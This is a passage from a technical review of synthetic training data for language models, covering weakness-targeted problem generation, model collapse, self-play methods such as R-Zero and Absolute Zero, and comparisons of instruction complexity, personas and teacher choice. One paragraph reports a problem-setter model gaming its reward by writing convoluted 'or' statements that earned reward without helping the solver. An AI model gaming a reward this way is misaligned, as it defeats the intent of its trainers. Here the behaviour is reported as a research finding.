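The recalculation matters most for the largest student. Its single-attempt score on AIME 2025 rose from 6.7 to 40.0, but its average over 32 attempts rose only from 24.6 to 31.8.

Even the smaller gains are substantial, but the control models received no new problems. The gains could therefore come from adding 40,000 new problems with answers from a strong model, whether or not those problems matched the student's weaknesses.

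Liang and colleagues also tested targeting with existing problems. They added 40,000 problems from Big-Math, a large collection, to the training set, choosing either those most similar to the problems the student had failed or a random sample. The student did better with the similar problems. It soon solved many of the random ones on every attempt, so they stopped providing a training signal. The two sets therefore differed in difficulty as well as subject, and random problems of equal difficulty might have worked just as well.

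The best difficulty also depended on how long training lasted. The researchers compared synthetic problems the student solved in 5–7, 3–5 or 1–4 of eight attempts. The easiest set gave the best scores at first but then stopped helping. The other two sets improved the student more slowly but for longer, and the hardest set gave the longest-lasting gains.

When Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct performed every step itself, its average rose by only 1.2 points, or by 0.4 when AIME was scored over 32 attempts. It rated its own problems generously and solved nearly half of them on every attempt. A stronger problem writer and answerer probably accounted for a good part of the gains in the main experiment.

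### Model collapse and the drift towards strong skills

Models can also get worse over repeated rounds when developers train each new one on data that earlier models wrote, a decline called model collapse. Rare material disappears first. Suppose 2% of the problems a model writes involve scheduling. A sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none, and a model trained only on that sample may write even fewer scheduling problems in the next round. Once a type of problem has vanished from the data, further rounds of the same process have no source to restore it from.

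The gap between a model's strong and weak skills can also widen while its average score stays steady. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, a July 2026 paper, estimated the arithmetic skills of Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after training on synthetic data accumulated over several rounds. Some strong skills, such as handling money, improved, while weak ones such as algebra and scheduling got worse. The paper attributes this to unguided data overrepresenting skills the model has already mastered, which gives it little practice on the weak ones.

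The paper's method, KITE, counters this drift by diagnosing weak skills in every round. It uses DINA, a statistical model from educational testing that estimates which skills a test-taker has mastered. (The name stands for "deterministic inputs, noisy and gate".) The probability that the student answers problem $j$ correctly is

$$
\Pr(r_j=1)=(1-s)^{\eta_j}\,g^{\,1-\eta_j},\qquad \eta_j=\prod_k \alpha_k^{q_{jk}}
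$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is 1 if the student has mastered skill $k$ and 0 if not, and $q_{jk}$ is 1 if problem $j$ requires that skill. The product $\eta_j$ is therefore 1 only if the student has every skill the problem needs. The slip parameter $s$ is the chance of failing despite having all those skills, and the guess parameter $g$ is the chance of succeeding without all of them. KITE sets both to 0.1.

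For example, the student might solve one of four problems like the truck problem with mixed units, which requires division and unit conversion. If the student can certainly divide and initially has a 50% chance of being able to convert units, this result has a probability proportional to 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.0009 if it can convert units and 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.0729 if it cannot. The estimated chance that it can convert units drops to 0.0009 / 0.0738, or about 1%. KITE treats a skill as weak if this estimate is below about 30%.

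DINA treats mastery as all or nothing, which makes it a crude measure for a model that is right about half the time. If only one skill is in doubt, each correct answer multiplies the odds of mastery by nine and each wrong answer divides them by nine. By this calculation, after 100 problems, a student with 52 correct answers almost certainly has the skill, and one with 48 almost certainly lacks it. A language model also produced the labels that link problems to skills, and no expert checked them. The paper calls the scores a heuristic for steering generation.

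### From weak skills to new problems

KITE turns each weak skill into a short description and puts it into the prompt for new problems. The student writes these problems itself. To keep it from repeating its favourite phrasings, KITE changes how it samples tokens. If $q(v)$ is the usual probability of token $v$ and $r(v)$ is its rank, with 1 for the most probable, the new probability is proportional to

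$$
q(v)\,r(v)^{0.75}
$$

If the top token has a probability of 0.6 and the tenth has 0.02, the top one is normally 30 times as likely. After the change, it is only about five times as likely.

The student generates 2,000 candidate problems in each round, and KITE selects 500 of them without reference answers. The student answers each candidate ten times, and KITE measures how much the answers differ in meaning, giving more weight to answers to which the student assigns higher probability. The score is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they split evenly between two unrelated meanings.

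KITE selects only from the middle 60% of candidates by this disagreement score. Problems with low scores may be too easy, or the student may be confidently wrong about them, while those with very high scores may be out of reach. This resembles the SwS difficulty range, but disagreement is only a proxy for solve rate. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini then checks and standardises the answers before training.

The table shows average scores on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general reasoning after five rounds. In each round, every synthetic method added data to the same human-written examples, and a fresh copy of the initial model was then trained on everything collected so far. CDS also targets weak skills but does not select by uncertainty.

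| Model | Initial | Human data only | Self-Instruct | CDS | KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 71.10 | 71.92 | 71.45 | 71.79 | 72.86 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.54 | 60.70 | 60.04 | 60.90 | 61.52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 46.32 | 47.48 | 46.70 | 47.63 | 48.44 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 43.45 | 44.55 | 43.90 | 44.57 | 45.23 |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 57.22 | 58.45 | 57.56 | 58.39 | 59.19 |

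Every model did worse when untargeted Self-Instruct problems were added to the human data than with human data alone. CDS roughly matched human data alone, and KITE beat it by 0.7 to 1.0 points. These gains are small, though KITE had the highest average for all five models. The evidence is strongest on GSM8K, where KITE's lead over the next-best method was larger than the variation between training runs.

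Targeting seems to have mattered more than KITE's other parts. Removing the weakness descriptions lowered Llama-3-8B's average from 45.2 to 43.2, slightly below the initial model's. The average was 44.9 without the sampling noise and 43.9 with a simpler measure of uncertainty. All the methods used gpt-5-mini to check answers, so this outside help does not explain KITE's lead, although it means the students were not improving entirely on their own.

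In a longer test, Llama-3.2-3B kept improving for nine rounds, though the gains shrank. This is limited evidence that KITE prevents collapse, because human data stayed in the training set throughout, and even the Self-Instruct models never fell below their starting averages. In a test on encyclopedia text, Llama-3-8B got steadily worse at predicting real text over five rounds of training on text sampled with high randomness, but it stayed stable with KITE's data. That version of KITE used no weakness descriptions, so the stability came from its other parts.

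### Models that set their own problems

SwS and KITE choose their problems between stretches of training. In self-play, the problem-setter is also trained, and its reward depends on how well a solver does on its problems. The setter and solver can be one model or separate copies of it.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model both to write problems and to solve them, and bases the problems on short Python programs. For example, the model might write a program that doubles a number and adds one, with 3 as the input. Python runs it and returns 7. The solver may then have to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program return 7, or write the program from several pairs of inputs and outputs. Python checks the solver's answer and screens out programs that crash or give different outputs when run twice.

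If the solver succeeds in a share $p$ of its attempts, the problem-setter's reward is

$$
r_{\text{set}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } p=0 \text{ or } p=1\\ 1-p & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

The formula gives the highest reward to problems that the solver almost always fails, although the paper describes it as favouring moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, a problem solved once earns 0.875 and a problem solved four times earns 0.5.

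Training started from a single program that returned its input unchanged. Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively on an average of coding and mathematics tests. The 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although this training used only code tasks. Some of these gains may be the usual benefit of teaching a base model to answer properly. However, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1.8 points more than the best comparable model trained by reinforcement learning on human-curated problems. On tests that resembled the training tasks, the smallest model's scores levelled off after about 200 steps, while the larger models kept improving.

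### When the solver marks its own work

Most mathematics problems in ordinary language do not come with a program that computes the answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used the solver's majority vote instead. A problem-setter and a solver start as copies of the same base model and take turns training. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the key. If $\hat p$ is the share of answers that match this key, the problem-setter's reward is

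$$
r_{\text{set}}=\max\left(0,\;1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|-\frac{|C|}{B}\right)
$$

where $|C|$ is the number of questions in the batch with similar wording, including the question itself, and $B$ is the batch size. The reward peaks when half of the answers agree. The solver then trains on questions where between three and seven of its ten answers agreed.

The solver's most common answer can be wrong. If five of its ten answers are 12 and three are 15, the question receives nearly the full reward even if 15 is correct, and the solver then learns to answer 12. Rewarding split votes pushes the problem-setter towards questions where the vote is least reliable.

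This problem grew over time. The table tracks Qwen3-4B-Base, which averaged 42.6 on mathematics before training. Gemini, a Google model, supplied the reference answers used to measure the accuracy of the answer keys.

| Round | Score, separate models | Correct keys | Score, one model in both roles | Correct keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
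| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and the score fell after the third. When one model played both roles, the score fell after the first round. In an earlier check on a different sample, with GPT-4o supplying the answers, accuracy was higher but declined similarly, from 79% to 63% over three rounds.

The decline probably has other causes besides wrong answer keys. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began to decline after the first round, when 70.6% of its keys were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when fewer than half of its keys were right. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models may also have lost diversity or amplified their own biases, as in model collapse.

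Training the problem-setter helped while the gains lasted. In the main results, the 4-billion-parameter solver averaged 45.0 with questions from an untrained problem-setter and 49.9 with questions from a trained one. The difference was smaller for the 8-billion-parameter solver, which averaged 52.1 with the untrained problem-setter and 53.7 with the trained one.

### Adding a diagnosis to self-play

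A split vote shows that a question is hard for the solver but not why. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) adds a diagnosis to R-Zero's procedure. Its method, DiagEvo, uses a separate 4-billion-parameter model to compare a failed solution with one that reached the majority answer. The model looks for the first point where the reasoning differs and records the cause in general terms.

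For example, two solutions to a logarithmic equation both found two candidate values, but only one checked which value was allowed. DiagEvo recorded the cause as a missing check after an algebraic step, and the problem-setter then wrote new questions that required such checks. DiagEvo stops targeting a cause directly once the solver's answers to those questions agree at least 70% of the time on average. Other questions have no assigned target, so they can reveal new weaknesses. The method also drops questions where the most common answer has less than 1.6 times as many votes as the second most common.

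With Qwen3-8B-Base, DiagEvo averaged 72.3 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 67.8 for R-Zero and 63.4 for the untrained model. A comparison within the method isolates the effect of targeting better:

| Questions | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted only | 69.5 | 37.2 |
| Targeted only | 70.1 | 37.6 |
| Both | 72.3 | 38.8 |

Targeted questions alone were barely better than untargeted ones. Most of the benefit came from combining the two, which may have helped by making the questions more varied as well as by addressing the model's weaknesses.

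Diagnosis also delayed the decline: the score peaked in the fifth round, rather than the third as with untargeted questions, and then fell to 71.4 by the seventh. Without the diagnosis or the stricter vote filter, the share of majority answers that were correct on a shared set of questions fell from 83% after the first round to 65% after the fifth. With both, it was 75% after the fifth.

### What an outside check can and cannot prevent

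R-Zero and DiagEvo do not check their training answers against an outside source, although DiagEvo used 600 human-labelled questions to adjust its settings and choose the best version of each model. Absolute Zero gets its answers from Python. *WIST* (2026) falls between these approaches. Its problem-setter bases each question and answer on a web document that the solver cannot see, which gives the answer some outside support. WIST's reward, like R-Zero's, is highest at a 50% solve rate.

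A problem-setter can write unhelpful problems even when the solutions are reliably checked. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model, the solver, to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which software verifies every step. They wanted it to solve as many as possible of 3,323 fixed problems. For each unsolved problem, a problem-setter wrote a related, easier one. When the problem-setter's reward depended only on the solver's success rate, it learned to write needlessly complicated statements. Eventually, over 80% of them had conclusions joined by "or". The solver could prove some of these, so the problem-setter earned rewards for them, but they did not help the solver with the original problems.

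The researchers therefore multiplied the usual reward by a score from a third copy of the model, the guide:

$$
r_{\text{set}}=r_{\text{solve}}\times r_{\text{guide}}
$$

The first factor is $1-p$, except that it is zero if the solver never succeeds or the problem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. The guide rates how clearly the problem is stated and how relevant it is to its unsolved target.

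With this change, the method passed the estimated limit of ordinary reinforcement learning in fewer than 80 rounds. Its own limit, estimated by fitting a curve to its progress, was 7% higher. After 200 rounds, the model had solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family solved in four attempts at each. The comparison favours the smaller model because it had trained on these problems and made 6.3 million attempts, about 1,900 for each original problem. But Lean checked every proof, so wrong answers cannot have inflated the count.

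Yang (2026), in *ANCORA*, also found that a formal check was not enough. When few attempts passed, the problem-setter collapsed unless other mechanisms kept it stable. Other recent work changes the reward. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a bonus for questions on which several solvers disagree. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the problem-setter based on where a problem moves the solver, and uses Python or Lean to check the answers.

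Most of these rewards have no fixed scale, because the solver changes during training. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (2026) points out that this makes problems from different stages hard to compare. A problem-setter can keep the success rate near 50% whether the solver improves, stays the same or gets worse. Its method instead generates optimisation problems and measures how much work a conventional solving program needs for each one. That program doesn't change during training, so if it has to do more work, the problems have become harder for it.

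## Comparing complexity, personas and weakness targeting

A developer with a limited budget may have to choose between making instructions more complex, varying them with personas and aiming them at a model's weaknesses. Published scores are little help in making this choice, because most papers use different student and teacher models, tests and amounts of data.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

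A fair comparison would train the same starting model on at least four datasets, one from general generation and one each for complexity, personas and weakness targeting. The same generator would write all the instructions, the same teacher would answer them, and the training settings would be identical. Each trained model would be tested on held-out benchmarks, which matter most for weakness targeting because it is the only one of the three that needs the student's test results to create its data.

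The amount of data is harder to hold constant, because complex instructions usually get longer responses. If responses average 800 tokens for complex instructions and 200 for simple ones, 10,000 complex examples contain four times as many response tokens as 10,000 simple ones. Cutting the complex dataset to 2,500 examples equalises the response tokens but leaves it with a quarter as many instructions. A careful study would therefore compare the datasets both at equal numbers of examples and at equal numbers of response tokens, and repeat each training run to measure random variation.

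No published study appears to compare all three goals in this way. Recent methods tend to combine goals instead. *Evolutionary Task Discovery*, for example, mixes skills, increases complexity and adapts tasks to the model's ability. A few studies do compare parts of two goals under similar conditions.

### Rewriting questions or collecting more answers

In *When Does Generating More Help?*, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) used the same starting questions and teacher model throughout, and varied what the teacher did with the questions. They took 1,833 mathematics and 2,010 physics questions from SuperGPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level problems. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered each question repeatedly, and the researchers kept up to 32 correct answers per question to train Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

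To test complexity, DeepSeek-V3.1 was used to rewrite the questions with an Evol-Instruct procedure, which left about four times as many questions after filtering. With the same number of answers per question, the rewritten questions gave better results, but they also supplied four times as many examples. When the number of examples was equal, the original questions gave better results. In mathematics, for instance, this comparison used one answer to each of about 7,300 rewritten questions and four answers to each original.

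In one test of personas, the teacher's prompt for each answer included a persona from Persona Hub. This changed how varied the answers were, but the student did no better than with ordinary sampling. The result is little evidence about the main use of personas, which is to vary the questions.

Adding new real questions was the best use of a large budget. Guo and colleagues explain this with a model of what the data can teach. Suppose one round of answers, with one answer per question, has a probability $q$ of showing the student some useful piece of reasoning. The chance that the student has still not seen it after $r$ rounds is $(1-q)^r$. After 32 rounds, this is 3% if $q$ is 10%, but 72% if $q$ is 1%. If the teacher never uses that reasoning on these questions, more answers cannot help. When many useful pieces are rare, the student's accuracy is approximately

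$$
P(r)\approx P_\infty-A\,r^{-\alpha}
$$

where $P_\infty$ is a ceiling set by the questions and the teacher, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants. The researchers fitted this formula to results with up to 16 answers per question and used it to predict accuracy with 32. The average error was 0.45 percentage points. A straight line on a logarithmic scale, which has no ceiling, had an error of 0.54, so these data are only weak evidence that a ceiling exists.

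The design also favoured the original questions. They came from the same benchmark as the test questions, so rewriting them probably moved the training data away from the style of the test. The rewritten questions also had no published answers to check the teacher's responses against.

### Separating personas from difficulty

*PIKA*, from October 2025, used personas to get harder instructions. The researchers chose personas from Persona Hub in specialised fields such as medicine and engineering, and had GPT-4o write one instruction for each. GPT-4o then wrote several responses to each instruction, and a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response, picked the best.

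The resulting dataset, PiKa, has 30,000 examples. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B separately on PiKa and on each of nine open datasets of 100,000 to a million examples. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for length, and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 demanding user requests on which a model judge compares responses with GPT-4's. The model trained on PiKa scored 32.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and 33.5% on Arena-Hard. The best scores from the other datasets were 25.2% and 23.9%. Meta's own Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on over 10 million examples, scored 28.4% and 24.5%.

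These results could reflect personas, difficulty, the teacher or the choice of responses. To separate the effects of personas and difficulty, the researchers trained models on 10,000 examples of four kinds. They made easier versions of the expert instructions by having a model simplify them once or twice while keeping the topic, then generated new responses. GPT-4o rated difficulty from 1 to 10.

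| Instructions | Difficulty | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written without personas | 3.11 | 13.84 | 15.53 |
| Written with personas, simplified twice | 2.91 | 21.86 | 14.95 |
| Written with personas, simplified once | 3.64 | 24.36 | 17.84 |
| Written with personas, original | 7.39 | 31.01 | 30.32 |

The instructions without personas were about as difficult as the persona instructions simplified twice, so comparing these two sets comes closest to isolating the effect of personas. With personas, the score was 8.0 points higher after the length correction but 0.6 points lower without it. The instructions without personas were also extremely repetitive. The average distance between an instruction's embedding and its nearest neighbour was 0.02, compared with 0.50 for the expert instructions. A simple list of topics might have reduced this repetition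 just as well as personas did.

Difficulty had a clearer effect. The original expert instructions scored 9.2 points higher than the twice-simplified ones with the length correction and 15.4 points higher without it. The corrected gap is much larger than the variation between three random samples of the expert data, whose corrected scores ranged from 30.1 to 31.0. But the harder instructions probably received longer and more detailed responses too. The paper concludes that difficulty is not enough without personas, but it did not test difficult instructions written without personas.

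### Evolving instructions and then diagnosing the model

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instructions through Data Synthesizing*, used complexity and weakness targeting one after the other. Their method has three main stages:

1. **Selecting seeds.** From about 7 million existing instructions, they chose 1.2 million that covered rare topics, needed more than four skills or were hard for Llama-2-7B to predict or learn.
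2. **Evolving.** A strong model rewrote the seeds with operations from Evol-Instruct. Another check removed poor rewrites, and the rest became conversations of one to four turns.
3. **Diagnosing.** A tuned model answered questions from the same distribution as the seeds. A stronger model compared its answers with reference answers, identified gaps in knowledge or skill, and wrote new instructions to address them.

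The final dataset has about 1.47 million examples. Llama-3-8B trained on it scored 36.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and 35.3% on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5% and 5.1% when trained on an older Evol-Instruct dataset of 143,000 examples. The new dataset is about ten times as large and also differs in its seeds and generator, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the diagnosis.

Du and colleagues measured the contribution of only the first stage. Training on a sample of the selected seeds gave 6.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 4.5% for an equally large random sample of the original pool. On Arena-Hard, the scores were 3.9% and 3.5%. They did not test the evolved instructions and the diagnosis separately.

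The researchers compared depth with coverage, using subsets of 20,000 examples from the finished dataset. Depth was the logarithm of an instruction's number of skill tags multiplied by the base model's loss on it. To measure coverage, they placed the instructions on a two-dimensional map by meaning and counted the occupied grid cells. Scores rose with both properties, and the researchers suggest that coverage matters more at this scale.

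That conclusion is based on how closely the scores followed a fitted line for each property. A close fit means that a property predicts the score well, but not that increasing the property produces a larger gain. The depth measure also combines complexity, measured from the tags, with something closer to difficulty, measured from the loss.

### The ranking depends on the ability tested

Even a perfectly matched comparison might not identify one best method, because the same data can improve one ability and weaken another. In April 2026, *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* showed this with existing data. Its method shows the model a candidate example and measures how much this helps the model predict the responses to related, demanding instructions. The method favours examples that help with less similar instructions and skips those too similar to examples already chosen.

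The researchers trained two models on the best 10% of examples from Alpaca-GPT4, which has simpler instructions, and from WizardLM's evolved data. In each cell below, the first score is for the full dataset and the second for the selected 10%.

| Student and data | MMLU (knowledge) | GSM8K (arithmetic) | MT-Bench (answer quality) | IFEval (checkable constraints) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 61.8 → 63.5 | 47.5 → 55.2 | 4.30 → 4.88 | 48.8 → 42.4 |
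| Llama-3.1-8B, WizardLM | 61.3 → 64.9 | 55.4 → 52.8 | 4.75 → 5.28 | about 53 → 51.2 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca-GPT4 | 51.4 → 54.7 | 18.7 → 28.5 | 3.80 → 4.18 | 41.7 → 38.4 |
| Mistral-7B, WizardLM | 51.2 → 56.3 | 32.4 → 29.4 | 3.97 → 4.40 | 50.9 → 48.4 |

Selection improved knowledge and answer quality in all four cases, but the full data always did better on IFEval. Arithmetic improved with one dataset and declined with the other. The researchers suggest that following constraints depends more on having enough varied examples than on the quality of each one.

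The comparison has no random 10% sample, so the gains may partly come from training less. A model trained for the same number of passes on a tenth of the data stays closer to its base version, which may help preserve its knowledge. In a separate medical test with 30% of the data, however, selected examples beat random ones on all three benchmarks with both models.

The study also gives reason not to use difficulty to predict how useful an example will be. The researchers ranked examples by how little the instruction helped the model predict the response, which is one measure of difficulty. In Alpaca-GPT4, only 10.1% of the hardest tenth were also in the most helpful tenth, about what chance would give. In WizardLM, 14.4% were. Across the full datasets, the rank correlations between difficulty and helpfulness were 0.39 and 0.26, although the abstract describes the relationship as negative.

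Weakness targeting has uneven effects too. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, removing the weakness descriptions from KITE lowered Llama-3-8B's GSM8K score by 4.9 points and its scores on the other three tests by only 0.8 to 1.6. Similarly, PiKa led in chat but not on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, where its average was 63.5, compared with 67.1 for the best open dataset and 67.4 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

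### The teacher and generator as rival explanations

A further experiment in *PIKA* suggests that the teacher can matter more than the instructions. When Llama-3-70B-Instruct replaced GPT-4o as the teacher, the average difficulty of the instructions stayed at 7.39, but GPT-4o's rating of the responses fell from 9.57 to 7.01. The student's length-corrected win rate fell from 31.0% to 14.6%, a larger change than the 9.2-point gap between easy and hard instructions. Magpie-Pro, an open dataset with much easier instructions, gave 15.4%. Difficult instructions therefore seem to help only when the teacher can answer them well.

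Larger models are not always better teachers. In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (November 2024) had 20 models answer the same 100,000 instructions and trained five small base models on the answers. Gemma-2-9B was usually a better teacher than Gemma-2-27B, and Llama-3.1-70B was better than Llama-3.1-405B.

On another set of 100,000 instructions, a 4-billion-parameter student averaged 16.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard with Qwen2.5-72B as the teacher, but only 5.7% with GPT-4. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judging put GPT-4's shorter responses at a disadvantage. They attribute the broader pattern to compatibility, since a student may not easily learn from responses to which it assigns too low a probability. Students also tended to do better with teachers from their own model family.

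The choice of generator can change which method looks best. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators*, introduced AgoraBench in December 2024 to compare models that write training data. Six models each wrote 10,000 examples in nine settings, covering mathematics, programming and general instructions. The student was always Llama-3.1-8B, and the score was the share of its official version's improvement that the new data recovered:

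$$
\text{PGR}=100\times\frac{s_{\text{trained}}-s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{official}}-s_{\text{base}}}
$$

Here each $s$ is a benchmark score. A negative result means that training lowered the base model's score, although the base model had worked examples in its prompt and the trained student had none. The table shows averages over the three subjects.

| Generator | Writing new examples | Answering fixed instructions | Improving existing examples |
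|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.8 | 35.2 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.3 | 26.9 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.1 | 28.8 | 17.9 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10.1 | 24.0 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.9 | 21.5 | −4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.8 | 19.4 | 5.6 |

GPT-4o was best at writing new examples, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best at improving existing ones, which includes making instructions harder. A comparison of rewriting with writing from scratch could therefore give a different result with another generator. Comparing the columns does not show which method is better, because each used different seed data. Models that were better at solving problems did not reliably produce more valuable data, although the larger Llama models did better than the smaller ones when they only had to answer fixed instructions.

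Both studies used models from 2024 and earlier, but newer tests also find that the choice of teacher has a large effect. Guo and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3.1 with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on the same questions, with 32 answers to each. Across two student models and two subjects, training on DeepSeek's answers led to scores 4.0 to 8.6 points higher than training on Qwen's. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) had two versions of OLMo-3-7B answer the same 250,333 instructions. Students learned more from the fully post-trained version than from the one with only instruction tuning, although both teachers were the same size.

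How the generator is trained can also matter. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Synthesis*, trained Llama-3-8B to write both instructions and responses by including both in the loss. A small student model trained on about 15,000 existing examples plus this generator's filtered output averaged 47.2 on six tests. It averaged 45.2 when the added data came from a generator trained with the usual loss, on responses only, and 45.6 without synthetic data. However, the first generator also supplied more filtered examples, about 15,900 compared with 11,000.

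### What each goal costs

The methods differ in how many model calls they need for each kept example. Evol-Instruct uses one call to rewrite an instruction, one to answer it and one to check that the rewrite adds something. If the filters remove 5% of the rewrites, this comes to about 3.2 calls per kept example. Once the personas exist, Persona Hub needs two calls, one for the problem and one for the answer.

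Filtering adds more model calls. With five candidate responses per instruction, PiKa needs six calls to GPT-4o and five to the reward model for each instruction, not counting rejected instructions. Each round of KITE takes 22,500 calls (2,000 to write problems, 20,000 to answer them and 500 to check the selected ones), or 45 per kept example, plus the diagnostic test. Most of KITE's calls go to a small student model, so 45 of them may still cost less than PiKa's six calls to GPT-4o.

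Selecting from existing data avoids writing new instructions, but scoring the candidates can take a lot of compute. The method in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* runs the model 16 times per candidate. Keeping a tenth of the candidates therefore takes 160 runs per kept example, although each run only scores text, which takes less compute than generating a response. An earlier method, NUGGETS, takes 2,000 runs per candidate.

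Weakness targeting also has to be repeated for every new student, since each needs its own test and possibly its own data. For CRAFT's finance data, a judge had to mark over 10,000 criteria to produce about 1,000 examples. Complex and persona-based datasets need no such test, and the same dataset can be used to train many students. For example, models trained on PiKa beat the official instruction-tuned versions of four Qwen2.5 models, with length-corrected gains of 0.2 to 8.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.

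Data based on one model's weaknesses can sometimes help another. Du and colleagues used Llama-2-7B to choose difficult seeds, and Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B models trained on the resulting data outperformed their official versions. Among the computer-use agents, the stronger agent benefited from data based on the weaker one's failures, but the weaker agent did not benefit from data based on the stronger one's. Neither dataset shows how much worse a new student model would do in ordinary instruction tuning if its data were not based on its own weaknesses.

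### The closest comparisons for each goal

The table gives the most informative comparisons for each goal, along with the effect of changing the teacher model as a reference for size. The tests differ, so the effect sizes can't be used to rank the goals.

| Goal | Best matched evidence | Size of effect | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Tree-Instruct: 1,000 instructions with ten added nodes, compared with 4,000 simple ones | 16.8 points higher on AlpacaEval | Responses of equal length |
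| Complexity | Guo and colleagues: rewritten questions, compared with more answers to the originals | Rewritten questions did worse with equal numbers of examples | A test in a different style from the original questions |
| Personas | *PIKA*: easy instructions with and without personas | 8.0 points higher with length correction, 0.6 lower without | Equally varied instructions written without personas |
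| Weakness targeting | CRAFT, compared with data from random prompts | 3.1 points higher on average | Randomly chosen skills from the same tree |
| Weakness targeting | KITE with and without weakness descriptions | 2.0 points higher on average | Descriptions of randomly chosen skills |
| Weakness targeting | IndustryLLM: failed questions, compared with random ones | Preferred in 51.6% of comparisons | Repeated training runs |
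| None (different teacher) | *PIKA*: GPT-4o, compared with Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 16.4 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 | Responses of equal length |
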